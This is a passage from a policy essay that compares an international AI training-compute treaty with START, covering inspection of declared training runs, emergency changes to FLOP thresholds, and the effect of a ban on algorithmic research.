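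A better reply to the problem of observation is that inspectors could learn more about a declared training run than anyone learned from watching a missile. Scher and colleagues cite START I's exchange of flight-test data as a precedent for sharing data about how chips are being used. Their draft goes much further by letting officials see the code and data in advance and ask for copies of the model during training. A developer may discover a better algorithm in secret, but to use it in a run of 10^24 FLOP it would need 1,000 H100s for more than three weeks. If those chips are in a declared facility, inspectors can watch them, and *How to Catch a GPU* finds that this kind of monitoring still works as dangerous models take less computation to train. The ability to find hidden facilities fails first. The reply therefore works well for large runs by companies that obey the law, but gets weaker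 as methods improve.

An AI agreement could also react faster than an arms treaty. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto it. START had no comparable emergency power and didn't need one, because missiles improved slowly. Such a power would help if a new architecture became public, but not if its inventors kept it secret.

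A ban on research could also narrow the large gap between the pace of improvement in AI training and in missiles. If the ban cut research effort by 90% and progress fell in proportion, efficiency would grow at a tenth of its present rate on a logarithmic scale. A g of 3 would become about 1.12, and methods would improve roughly fivefold in 15 years. That is still faster than missiles improved, but governments could offset it with a reduction like the one they made in warheads. START would then be a fairly good model for a training cap, except that the parties would have to restrict research on algorithms, whereas START let engineers on both sides keep designing better missiles.
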